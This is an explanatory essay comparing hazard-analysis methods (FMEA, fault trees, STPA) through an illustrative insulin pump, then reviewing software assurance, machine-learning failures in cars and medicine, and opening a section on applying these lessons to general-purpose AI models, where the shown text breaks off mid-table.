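### Two old methods applied to an insulin pump

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to lower the glucose in their blood. Too much insulin can knock them unconscious or kill them within hours, and too little can make them dangerously ill within a day. An automatic insulin pump has a sensor that measures glucose every five minutes, a computer that calculates the dose, and a motor that pushes insulin through a thin tube into the body. The pump described here is simplified, and its scores and failure rates are invented for illustration.

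In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list the ways each part could fail, then work out the effects. They often score each failure from 1 to 10 for its severity, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number, and engineers deal with the failures with the highest numbers first.

| Failure | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Risk priority number |
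|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor reads far too high | Overdose | 10 | 4 | 6 | 240 |
| Tube blocks | Too little insulin | 7 | 5 | 4 | 140 |
| Motor runs without a command | Overdose | 10 | 2 | 4 | 80 |
| Battery runs out | Pump stops | 7 | 4 | 1 | 28 |

The table correctly draws attention to the sensor, but it ranks a runaway motor, which could kill, below a blocked tube. Some hospitals guard against this by also acting on any failure with a high severity score. Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, found such a rule in 16 of 62 studies. The threshold for a "high risk" risk priority number varied from about 20 to 300.

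Fault tree analysis works backwards from one accident. Analysts ask what could directly cause it, then what could cause each of those causes. They join causes with OR if any one is enough, and with AND if all have to occur together. Suppose the pump's designers add a switch that cuts the motor's power if it runs too long, and a software check that rejects implausible sensor readings. An overdose now requires one of two pairs of failures:

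- The motor runs without a command (1 in 1,000 per year) AND the cut-off switch does not work (1 in 100).
- The sensor reads far too high (1 in 50 per year) AND the software check accepts the reading (1 in 1,000).

Engineers call each pair a minimal cut set, meaning the smallest combination of failures that can cause the accident. If the failures in each pair are independent, multiplying their probabilities gives 0.00001 for the first pair and 0.00002 for the second. Either pair is enough to cause an overdose, so the total probability is about 0.00003 per pump per year, or about three overdoses a year among 100,000 pumps.

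This calculation shows designers where an improvement would help most. Halving the sensor's failure rate would cut overdoses by a third, while halving the motor's would cut them by only a sixth. Fault trees can also include digital equipment. Turner, Wheeler and colleagues, in *Assessment of Hazard Analysis Methods for Nuclear Power Cyber Security*, cite a fault tree for a circulating water system. It identified eight pairs of digital faults, and each pair could disable the system without human error or broken hardware.

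### What software does to the calculation

The estimate of three overdoses a year holds only if the failures are independent. Suppose damp in the casing causes one in ten motor runaways and always disables the cut-off switch too. The probability of both failures together then rises about elevenfold, from 1 in 100,000 to roughly 1 in 9,200. Safety engineers have long known about this problem, and the aviation industry's recommended process includes a separate analysis of common causes. The problem is harder to solve for software, because even separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs.

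The calculation also needs failure rates. Engineers can estimate how often a switch fails by testing thousands of switches, but the 1 in 1,000 for the software check is different because the check gives the same answer whenever the same conditions return. Its "failure rate" depends on how often a reading that the programmers handled wrongly will occur in pumps in daily use. Nobody knows this in advance, and testing can't establish very low rates. Analysts can still easily write down a number, as AECL did with its figure of one in 100 billion.

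Both methods also treat an accident as a chain of events, in which one failure leads to another. But the pump works in a loop, because each dose changes the glucose level, which changes the next dose. Injected insulin keeps working for several hours. If the software uses only the current glucose level, it will give a dose after lunch, detect a level that is still high five minutes later and give another. Within an hour, the wearer could have a dozen doses still active. Every part has met its specification, so this overdose appears in neither the table nor the fault tree.

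In *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson attributes this to analysing parts separately. Engineers who do so assume that each part behaves the same alone as in the whole system, and that feedback between parts doesn't matter. She considers these assumptions reasonable for many systems but not for complex ones.

Analysts could still add a box to the fault tree for "software commands too much insulin". Leveson herself co-wrote a 1983 paper on fault trees for software, and there are also versions of FMEA for software. But the fault tree gives little guidance on what causes to write beneath that box. A software engineer might miss overlapping doses, which a diabetes specialist would probably think of at once.

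### STAMP and CAST

Leveson's alternative, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats an accident as the result of inadequate control, meaning that the system's design, development or operation did not enforce a limit needed for safety, or "safety constraint". For the pump, one safety constraint would be that the wearer must never have more active insulin than their glucose level requires.

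STAMP covers broken parts too. In Leveson's description of the 1986 Challenger disaster, the space shuttle's rubber O-rings did not adequately control the release of hot gas. STAMP also covers wrong process models, missing feedback, and poor decisions by managers and regulators, whom it treats as controllers.

Leveson uses the 1984 chemical disaster at Bhopal, India, to show what a chain of events leaves out. A worker washing pipes did not insert a required disc. But the plant's owners had already cut staff, put off maintenance and stopped refrigeration to save money, and a similar leak had occurred the year before. She concludes that something else would have caused an accident even if the worker had inserted the disc. Nobody can prove that, but the possibility is a good reason to investigate the cuts as well as the missing disc.

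Almost any accident can be described as "inadequate control", so no accident could prove STAMP wrong. A better test of the model is whether people who use it find hazards that others overlook. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) describes two procedures based on STAMP. CAST analyses past accidents, while STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) searches for hazards in advance.

Investigators using CAST draw the system's control structure, from the machine's operators up to its regulators. For each controller, they ask what it was responsible for, what it assumed and why its decisions seemed reasonable at the time. The last question matters in cases such as the 1994 "friendly fire" shooting down of a US helicopter over Iraq. The official chain of events included the helicopter pilots not changing to the required radio frequency. But according to an independent account cited by Leveson, the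 US commander had exempted helicopters because of a different safety concern, so the pilots were following orders.

### STPA on the same pump

STPA has four steps. In the first, analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the pump, the loss is the wearer's death or serious injury, and the two hazards are too much active insulin in the wearer's body and too little.

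Next, they draw the control structure, which shows who or what sends commands and receives feedback. The pump's computer commands the motor and receives readings from the glucose sensor. The wearer can ask the computer for a mealtime dose or pause the pump, and receives information from the screen and alarms. A doctor sets the dose limits and sees the wearer's records. The manufacturer updates the software and receives complaints.

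In the third step, analysts take each command in turn and ask when it would be unsafe. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, lists four types of unsafe control action. For the command "deliver a dose", they might look like this:

| Type | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | Glucose is high and no earlier insulin is at work, but the computer gives no dose | Too little insulin |
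| Given when unsafe | The computer gives a dose while earlier insulin is still bringing glucose down | Too much insulin |
| Given too early or too late | The mealtime dose arrives two hours after the meal | Too little insulin, then perhaps too much |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The motor keeps running after the full dose | Too much insulin |

In the last step, analysts look for scenarios that could lead to each unsafe action. Why might the computer give a dose while earlier insulin is still working? One possibility is that its process model is wrong:

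1. The wearer eats lunch, and the pump gives a large dose.
2. An hour later, the wearer changes the battery.
3. The computer restarts with its estimate of active insulin set to zero, because the designers stored the estimate in memory that loses its contents without power.
4. The sensor correctly reports that glucose is still high, so the computer gives a second large dose.

This scenario begins with an ordinary battery change, and the overdose can happen without any part breaking. The FMEA table also listed the battery, but with the lowest score, because the only effect listed was that the pump stops.

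The analysts can now write a safety constraint that the computer must not give a dose for high glucose unless it knows how much earlier insulin is still working. To meet it, the designers could store the dose record in permanent memory. They could also make the pump warn the wearer and give only a small background supply of insulin if the record is missing after a restart. But if the pump gives only this supply for too long, the wearer will have too little insulin, which is the other hazard. The designers therefore need a time limit, such as five hours, by which the old doses have mostly worn off.

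A careful team could have found this scenario with an FMEA by asking what happens after someone replaces the battery. STPA makes that question more likely to come up, because it requires the team to consider each command in both safe and unsafe conditions. But it would not show how often people change the battery soon after a large dose.

### Do analysts find more with STPA?

Several studies have compared the methods. The most carefully controlled is *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015). The researchers trained 21 students at the University of Stuttgart for two hours in each method, then divided them into three groups. Each group used all three methods, with a different system for each method. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) compared the work of two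 analysts on a system that warns drivers of a collision and brakes if they don't respond.

The table also includes a comparison by Leveson's own team, which Abdulkhaleq and Wagner summarise, and a case from 2006 that Kim cites in *STPA to Subsea*.

| System | Analysts | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train doors, anti-lock brakes, aircraft collision avoidance | 21 students in three groups | Share of the safety requirements found: STPA 44%, FMEA 33%, fault trees 23% | Abdulkhaleq and Wagner |
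| Automatic emergency braking in cars | One for each method | STPA 22 hazards, FMEA 21 | Sulaman and colleagues |
| Aircraft wheel brakes | Leveson's team | STPA found hazards that the aviation industry's recommended process had omitted, especially in software, human factors and operations | Abdulkhaleq and Wagner |
| US missile defence | Two people, for three months | STPA found so many flaws that deployment was delayed by six months | Kim |

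The students found the most requirements with STPA but also took longest with it, averaging 116 minutes, compared with 94 for FMEA and 88 for fault trees. Per minute, they still found about 10% more requirements with STPA than with FMEA. The three methods' shares of the requirements add up to 100%, so they measure how much each method contributed to the total, not how complete its list was. STPA's lead over FMEA was smaller in the range of requirement types, where STPA averaged 70% of all the types found and FMEA 63%. The experiment produced only nine group reports, three for each method.

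The study of car brakes had the most even result. Its matched list contains 30 hazards, of which both analysts found 11, the STPA analyst alone found 11 and the FMEA analyst alone found eight. The hazards that only one analyst found included unwanted braking after a false signal (STPA) and an attacker who imitates a measuring device (FMEA). STPA gave more detailed causes, such as delayed messages between parts.

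In that study, the analyst who used FMEA had 20 years in industry, while the one who used STPA had at most five years of experience in the field. STPA may have helped a less experienced analyst match a veteran, or the veteran may have worked at a different level of detail. It is impossible to tell which, because only one person used each method.

Advocates of STPA ran some of the more favourable comparisons. Leveson's team compared STPA, her own method, with a rival process, and Abdulkhaleq's doctoral thesis developed a software safety approach based on STPA. Sulaman and colleagues, who invented neither of the methods they compared, concluded that the results were similar. The favourable results may still be right, but independent teams should repeat the comparisons.

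The missile defence case has a different weakness. Engineers had already analysed the system with standard methods, and two new people might have found many of the flaws by spending another three months using those same methods.

Other reviews are mostly positive about STPA but often recommend combining it with older methods. Teikari's review of hazard analysis for nuclear control systems, written at the Finnish research centre VTT, reports that in some systems STPA has found faults that traditional methods missed. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* rates STPA above functional hazard analysis, which examines the ways each function of a system could go wrong. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security in autonomous maritime systems* cites comparisons for ships, robots and cars, including one that recommends using STPA with FMEA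 and another that found advantages and disadvantages in every method tested.

Turner and colleagues explain why it makes sense to combine FMEA and STPA. FMEA examines single failures better than most methods, but it doesn't deal well with timing or complex interactions. STPA covers interactions, but it isn't designed to examine single failures and becomes tedious for complex systems. The car study supports using both, since an engineer who used only one would have missed at least eight hazards.

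### Rankings, skill and evidence from accidents

STPA does not give probabilities, which makes its results hard to use when a regulator sets a numerical limit or a team has to prioritise. One radiotherapy study covered by Hindmarsh and colleagues applied both STPA and FMEA to the same kind of treatment. FMEA produced 132 failure modes, and STPA produced 83 unsafe control actions with 472 causal scenarios. These counts measure different things, so the larger number doesn't show that STPA found more dangers. A hospital using the STPA results would still have to decide which of the 472 scenarios to address first, without probabilities to guide it.

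*A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy* (2026), an STPA study of another radiotherapy system, prioritized scenarios by how much they interested the local department, which it acknowledges was subjective. It also lists STPA's unfamiliarity and the time the method takes as possible limitations.

FMEA's numbers are more subjective than they look. Hindmarsh and colleagues warn against comparing risk priority numbers between hospitals, because teams use different scales and the scores depend on local working practices. A precise-looking rating can also hide a bad assumption, as Boeing's rating of MCAS did. STPA produces no numbers, which is a disadvantage for hardware with known failure rates but much less of one for software.

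The quality of an STPA also depends on the analyst, especially in the last step, when the analyst has to think of scenarios. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal procedure to help beginners who get stuck and to let reviewers look for gaps, which should make results more consistent. The need for such a procedure also suggests that earlier analysts had too little guidance to know when their list of scenarios was complete.

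There is very little evidence that STPA has reduced accidents. Hindmarsh and colleagues collected data on hazards and recommendations, not injuries, so their review can't show whether either method made patients safer. They found that hazard analysis often leads to weak remedies. The most common recommendations concerned procedures (in 62% of studies), checks (54%) and training (44%), and very few studies proposed redesigning a process to remove the danger. Hospitals often can't change the machines they buy, so STPA may be more useful to manufacturers.

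Aviation accidents are now too rare for researchers to test quickly whether STPA reduces them. An aircraft type with 2 million flights a year and the average accident rate of fourth-generation aircraft would have one fatal accident every 12.5 years. If STPA halved that rate, there would be one every 25 years, and it would take decades to distinguish the improvement from luck. Researchers could learn more from near misses or from blind comparisons of the methods.

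### Does disciplined development already work?

Some engineers think disciplined development is the main protection against dangerous software, whichever hazard analysis a team uses. The main standard for such development in civil aviation is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. Developers first determine how bad the consequences would be if the software went wrong. Software that could cause a catastrophe is level A and has to meet 71 objectives. Level D software, whose errors would have only minor effects, has to meet 26, and level E software none.

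The objectives cover planning, requirements, design, code, testing and change control. Engineers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They must also account for any code that no requirement explains. At level A, people other than the authors must do many of the checks.

Level A also requires an unusually strict form of testing called modified condition/decision coverage, which has to show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. In a simplified version of the Warsaw rule, the software allows reverse thrust only if both the left and right wheels carry weight. Engineers would need to test it with weight on both sides, on the left only and on the right only. To pass the last two tests, the software has to keep the reversers shut. Even tests this strict would therefore have confirmed the behaviour that contributed to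 the accident.

DO-178C mainly covers whether software meets its requirements. Other parts of the certification process have to establish whether those requirements are safe. Boeing's "major" rating for MCAS corresponds to level C. Level A checks alone would have given Boeing more confidence that the software met its specification, but they would not have corrected the dangerous design in that specification.

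Drawing on long experience with critical systems, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) write in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure of verification, the process of establishing that software satisfies its requirements. The industry achieved this with fairly elementary but slow and expensive techniques, mainly code reviews, automated code analysis and testing. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute "all modern aircraft failures" to shortcomings in requirements validation, the process of establishing that the safety requirements deal with all the hazards.

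This claim can't be literally true, because engines also break and pilots also make mistakes. They also don't list the accidents behind it. But if they mean accidents in which software played an important part, it fits Warsaw, Moscow, Qantas 72 and the 737 MAX. In each case, the main software problem was a rule that did not suit the situation.

The case for disciplined development is therefore strong for coding errors in airliners, but much weaker for requirements errors. Bloomfield and Rushby largely agree with Leveson about where the remaining danger lies. They consider good safety requirements extremely difficult to write and hazard analysis even harder, and they think both depend on human skill and experience. Hazard analysis is one of the eight steps in their process, and engineers could use STPA for it without giving up anything in DO-178C.

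They also recommend adding a guard, a separate and fairly simple device that keeps a system within safe limits without relying on anyone to foresee every cause of an accident. The insulin pump could have a second chip that stops the motor if the total dose over five hours exceeds a limit set by the doctor. This could prevent a large overdose from overlapping doses or a battery change, even if nobody had thought of either. The doctor would still have to set the limit high enough for a large meal, so smaller overdoses would remain possible.

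### Safety cases

Disciplined development produces a lot of evidence, and somebody has to decide whether it is enough. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. For the insulin pump, the main claim might be that it will not give a dangerous overdose during normal use at home. Supporting claims would cover the sensor, the software, the motor and the wearer's instructions, each backed by test results or analysis. Britain made safety cases a legal requirement for offshore oil and gas installations after the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people.

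A safety case makes the reasoning visible, so a reviewer can object to a particular step. But the people who write it may look only for evidence that supports the conclusion they want. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

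Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, consider complacency and confirmation bias the main dangers. In their own version, Assurance 2.0, reviewers can attach a specific doubt, called a "defeater", to any part of the argument. Whoever wrote the argument must refute the doubt or openly accept it as a remaining risk. A reviewer of the pump might write that the computer could lose its record of earlier doses when the wearer changes the battery. The designers would have to answer that objection, but only if a reviewer had thought of it.

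## Do the same problems return when machine learning controls cars, aircraft and medical devices?

Reviewers of the insulin pump could at least read the rule that sets each dose, because somebody had written it. Instead of writing a rule, engineers who use machine learning collect many examples, such as street photographs in which people have marked every pedestrian. A training procedure then adjusts millions of numbers inside a program until its answers mostly match the marks. Cars use these programs to recognise what is on the road, and hospitals use them to find tumours in X-ray images.

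### What changes when behaviour is learned?

The braking software at Warsaw met a specification that turned out to be dangerous, but a learned component has no full written specification. The National Academies committee treats the training examples as the specification and says it "will always be incomplete", because nobody can collect every possible input. A requirements error then takes the form of a gap in the data. If the training photographs include nobody crossing a road in a wheelchair at night, the program may miss such a person, and no reviewer can find the gap by reading a document.

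The program also works well only if the conditions it is used in resemble those in its training data. Researchers call a mismatch "distribution shift". It often occurs when a hospital with many veterans or rural patients installs a program trained on scans from a university hospital.

Machine learning performs worst on rare cases, because training usually aims for the lowest average error. Suppose a set of photographs shows 9,900 ordinary pedestrians and 100 unusual ones. A program that misses 1% of the ordinary pedestrians and 50% of the unusual ones makes 149 errors, while a program that misses 2% and 5% makes 203. Training favours the first program, even though it misses ten times as many unusual pedestrians.

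A program can also reach the right answer for the wrong reason. The committee describes one that distinguished bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background. More test photographs from the same collection would not expose the mistake, because the bears in them would also be standing in snow.

Such mistakes are hard to trace. After the Therac-25 accidents, programmers could point to the instructions that skipped a check. A machine-learning program's wrong answer results from millions of numbers combined, so engineers usually add examples and retrain the program, which may change its answers to other inputs. DO-178C's rule that engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it has no obvious equivalent for such programs.

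The National Academies committee contrasts the 97.0% accuracy of a leading image-recognition program with the one-in-a-billion error rate that safety engineers commonly require. The comparison is rough, because the accuracy is per photograph while safety engineers usually set limits per hour of operation, and because the 97% counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the program's five best guesses. But these differences are far too small to close the gap. If several sensors were each wrong 3% of the time, and independently of one another, a car would need six for all of them to be wrong together less than once in a billion times. Their errors would not be independent, though, because fog can make several wrong at once, much as the same parts of a problem confused several of Knight and Leveson's students.

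The committee concludes that, as of the end of 2024, learned components fall short of safety-critical standards. Much of its research agenda is meant to let the rest of the system compensate. For example, it wants components to give calibrated estimates of their uncertainty, so that answers with a stated probability of 99% are right 99% of the time. A car could then slow down when it can't identify an object ahead.

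The committee also describes a development method that divides a car's operating conditions into scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing in rain. Each scenario has its own accuracy target, so good results on easy roads can't hide bad ones on hard roads. A separate team collects its own data for testing.

Each component would also need a detector for inputs unlike anything in its training. The committee acknowledges that engineers can test the detector only with novelties they have thought of, and can't check before deployment whether these resemble those the component will meet. To address this, it proposes an "outer loop", in which engineers find novel cases in service, collect data on them and retrain the component. This is fly-fix-fly again, and it is safe only if the car gets through its first encounter with each novelty without hurting anyone.

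### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded its record of her movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a marked crossing.

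The system registered the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but held off braking for one second, a delay that Uber had added to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. The operator was the backup, but she was looking at her phone, and Uber had stopped putting a second person in its test cars some months earlier. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, with Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors.

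Unstable labels are a typical weakness of learned perception, but discarding the records and delaying braking were ordinary design decisions. An analyst using STPA could have questioned both decisions by asking when a late braking command would be dangerous, without knowing how the classifier worked.

### Cars that need a supervisor

Drivers of many ordinary cars now have much the same job as Uber's operator. Partial automation, which the industry calls Level 2, steers and controls the speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over without warning. More than half of the 2023 models from nine large manufacturers were capable of Level 2 automation.

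The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in early 2024 that killed three people. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, its hands-free mode, hit a stationary car at night at over 70 mph, and neither the driver nor the car braked.

In San Antonio, the driver kept glancing at the car's screen. A camera monitored his gaze, but even a brief look at the road reset its timer. In Philadelphia, the driver was impaired by alcohol and had probably placed her phone in line with the road, where the camera could not distinguish looking at the phone from looking at the road. She was also travelling about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone, which BlueCruise allowed.

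The Philadelphia car's sensors detected the stopped vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, but the software's confidence in the reading was too low to trigger braking. Radar can register bridges and other fixed objects as obstacles, so designers are reluctant to let radar alone trigger emergency braking. Uber's designers had faced the same choice between false alarms and missed dangers.

Two crashes are too few to show whether partial automation does more harm than good. The best comparison that the NTSB cites is a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that American car insurers fund. It compared Nissans and BMWs that had partial automation with similar cars that had only warnings and emergency braking, and found no reduction in crashes. The study suggests that partial automation is a convenience with little safety benefit, though the cars dated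 from 2013 to 2019 and newer systems may do better.

Raw incident counts don't show which manufacturer's system is safer, because manufacturers learn of incidents in different ways. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents involving partial automation to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), about 85% of the total for all manufacturers. But most of Tesla's reports came from data that its cars transmit, while Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum nearly two weeks after it happened.

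### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis have no supervisor in the car, and their record is much better. Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes its own comparison with human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. A separate study, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reached a similar result with older data.

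| | Waymo | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the research | Waymo | Car insurers |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021–2024 |
| Comparison group | Human drivers on similar streets in the same areas, weighted by where Waymo drives | Human drivers in the same four cities, about 222 billion miles |
| Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Other result | 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death | 68% fewer crashes that people would normally report to the police |

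Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers. The human figure is adjusted upward because researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower. Its advantage was greatest at intersections, where it had 96% fewer injury crashes than expected. The reduction for rear-end collisions was 48%, perhaps because even a perfect driver can't stop another car from hitting theirs from behind.

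IIHS had to judge which of 736 crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and it kept only 22%. Its result for Waymo is based on 64 driverless crashes and varies a lot by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The study is not wholly independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage, but the insurers behind IIHS have little to gain from making a dangerous car look safe.

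Both studies compare Waymo with the average driver, and that average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting. They show that replacing this mix of drivers prevents crashes, but not that Waymo drives better than a sober, attentive person. The cities also have very little snow. The results do not apply to other companies either, since IIHS could not calculate rates for Waymo's competitors, which do not publish their driverless mileage.

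There is less evidence about deaths. American drivers average roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so we would expect only about three over the distance Waymo has driven, which is too few for a precise comparison.

Being safer than a human driver is also a much lower standard than the one airliners must meet. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with serious injury or death. At an assumed average of 15 mph, its cars had driven for about 18 million hours, which works out to one such crash per 6 million hours. The limit for a catastrophic failure in an airliner is one per billion flight hours. A learned component can therefore make a taxi safer than one driven by a person and still fall far short of what an airliner requires.

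### The school bus problem

Waymo's low crash rate has not spared it from the interaction problems that Leveson describes. Its cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, the change made the older feature dangerous:

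1. A car stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus with flashing red lights.
2. The new prediction method led the software to classify the car as being in the bus's way.
3. The older feature then moved the car on, past a bus that children might be boarding or leaving.

Nobody was hurt, but Waymo learned of 12 traffic citations. The report does not say how much of either function came from machine learning, and two pieces of handwritten code could have interacted in the same way.

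By 17 November 2025, Waymo had installed a correction in all 3,067 affected cars. But on 12 January 2026 another of its cars passed a school bus in Austin, and this time a person was involved in the decision. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on. Five human drivers also passed the bus, so the mistake was not unique to the automation, but they could see the bus directly, while the assistant was judging the scene from another state.

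In November 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the correction was adequate. The investigation covers 2,895 cars. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said the correction was complete.

### Radiologists and endoscopists

In medicine, the program usually advises a doctor, who makes the decision, so the main questions are whether the two do better together and how using the program affects the doctor's skill.

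*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two breast cancer screening procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read every X-ray. In the other, a program scored each X-ray for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the X-rays, and two read those with the highest scores.

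| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Because the women were assigned to the procedures at random, the AI-supported procedure almost certainly caused the higher detection rate. It did not increase false alarms, and earlier results showed that it reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

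It is less clear how much the women benefited. The groups should have had about the same number of cancers, but doctors diagnosed 420 with AI and 355 without. Some of the extra 65 would probably have been found later without AI, and earlier treatment may help those women. Others may have been growing too slowly to ever cause harm. Cancers diagnosed between screenings are a better measure of what screening missed. These were 12% less common with AI, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

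The trial measured how well radiologists did with the program running. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors did without AI after it had been introduced at their centres. In late 2021, four Polish centres began using a program that highlights possible growths while a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The researchers compared examinations done without the program in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648.

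Bainbridge's argument predicts this decline, but the study's design can't show that the program caused it. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use the program, and other things changed too. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the later period, including 734 with the program, so doctors may have been more hurried. Even with the program, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it earlier. Lost skill or a healthier group of patients might explain part of that. Three months is also a short time for doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose a skill.

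Both findings could be true, because a program can help doctors find more disease while it works but leave them worse at finding it when it doesn't. Onnasch and colleagues found the same trade-off in laboratory experiments. To test this properly, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to work with or without the program for months, then test them all without it.

### What aviation regulators accept

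Aviation regulators have moved more slowly. EASA published its first regulatory proposal on machine learning, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, in November 2025. It covers programs that assist people or work in a team with them, but not ones that act without human supervision. Developers would have to define the conditions in which the program will operate and show that the training data represent those conditions, which is close to what the National Academies committee recommends. EASA's earlier guidance, from 2024, covers only programs that stop learning before approval.

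The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) makes a similar distinction between "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, and "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. The agency wants to start with lower-risk uses and build on experience. The roadmap is a plan for developing approval methods and does not give manufacturers one to follow yet.

Freezing the program before approval means engineers test the same version that flies. But every retrained version is then new software, and the A320 recall showed that an update can remove a strength nobody knew the old version had. Neither document relaxes the existing limits on failure rates, so for a critical function, a manufacturer would probably have to pair the learned component with the kind of guard Bloomfield and Rushby recommend.

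### Which of the four changes are recurring?

The problems of computer control are recurring with machine learning. Designers can overlook a situation whether they write rules or collect examples, and a situation missing from a million photographs is harder to notice than one missing from a document. As with airliners, new kinds of software failure in driverless taxis have come with fewer crashes, at least at Waymo.

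Problems caused by complexity are also returning, and they show no sign of easing. The school bus problem came from an interaction between two functions that each had a sensible purpose, and the violations continued after the engineers found and corrected that interaction.

New technology is becoming less dangerous where companies record what their cars do. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known school bus violation on 22 September 2025, and the company began installing a fix 44 days later. By contrast, a rare fault in an airliner can stay hidden for years. But this advantage depends on the manufacturer. Ford, for example, was slow to learn about its two fatal crashes.

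Human roles are changing in opposite directions. The supervisor's problem is clearly recurring in cars with partial automation and may be recurring in hospitals. In driverless taxis it is reversing, since nobody in the car has to take over, though some of the judgement has moved to remote assistants. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) reports that Tesla began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026 with a few cars that have no steering wheel or pedals, and that the regulator opened an audit of their certification the same day. Safety in such a car doesn't depend on a passenger being ready to drive. If something goes wrong, the car can stop, unlike an airliner in flight, but it has to stop somewhere safe. The fatal crash in San Antonio happened because a car was standing still in the middle lane of a motorway.

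## Which lessons carry over to general-purpose AI models and agents?

Developers of a general-purpose AI model, such as Anthropic's Claude, don't know whether a customer will ask it to write software, explain a blood test or draft a contract, whereas engineers who build a driverless taxi know it has to carry people along roads. Companies also turn general-purpose models into agents, which take actions on a computer, such as running programs or sending email, as well as answering questions.

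Some researchers think AI companies are repeating mistakes that safety engineers learned to recognise decades ago. Others think general-purpose AI models and agents differ so much from aircraft and insulin pumps that the old lessons only partly apply.

### The case for transfer

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues in detail that the lessons apply. AUC is a common measure of how well a model sorts cases. The title echoes Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which blamed car design for injuries that manufacturers were blaming on drivers.

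Kroll and colleagues argue that safety is a property of the whole system of people, organisations and software. Benchmark scores (results on a standard set of test tasks) and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people want from it) describe only one component, the model. Suppose a hospital's chatbot sometimes recommends a drug that is dangerous for a particular patient, and a nurse has to catch the error. A better model will make fewer errors, but whether the remaining ones reach patients depends partly on how much time the nurse has to check.

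Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Someone who studied only the underlying model could not tell which product was more dangerous.

Kroll and colleagues list six "unlearned lessons" from past disasters and describe how each appears in AI companies:

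| Unlearned lesson | Past example | How it appears in AI |
|---|---|---|
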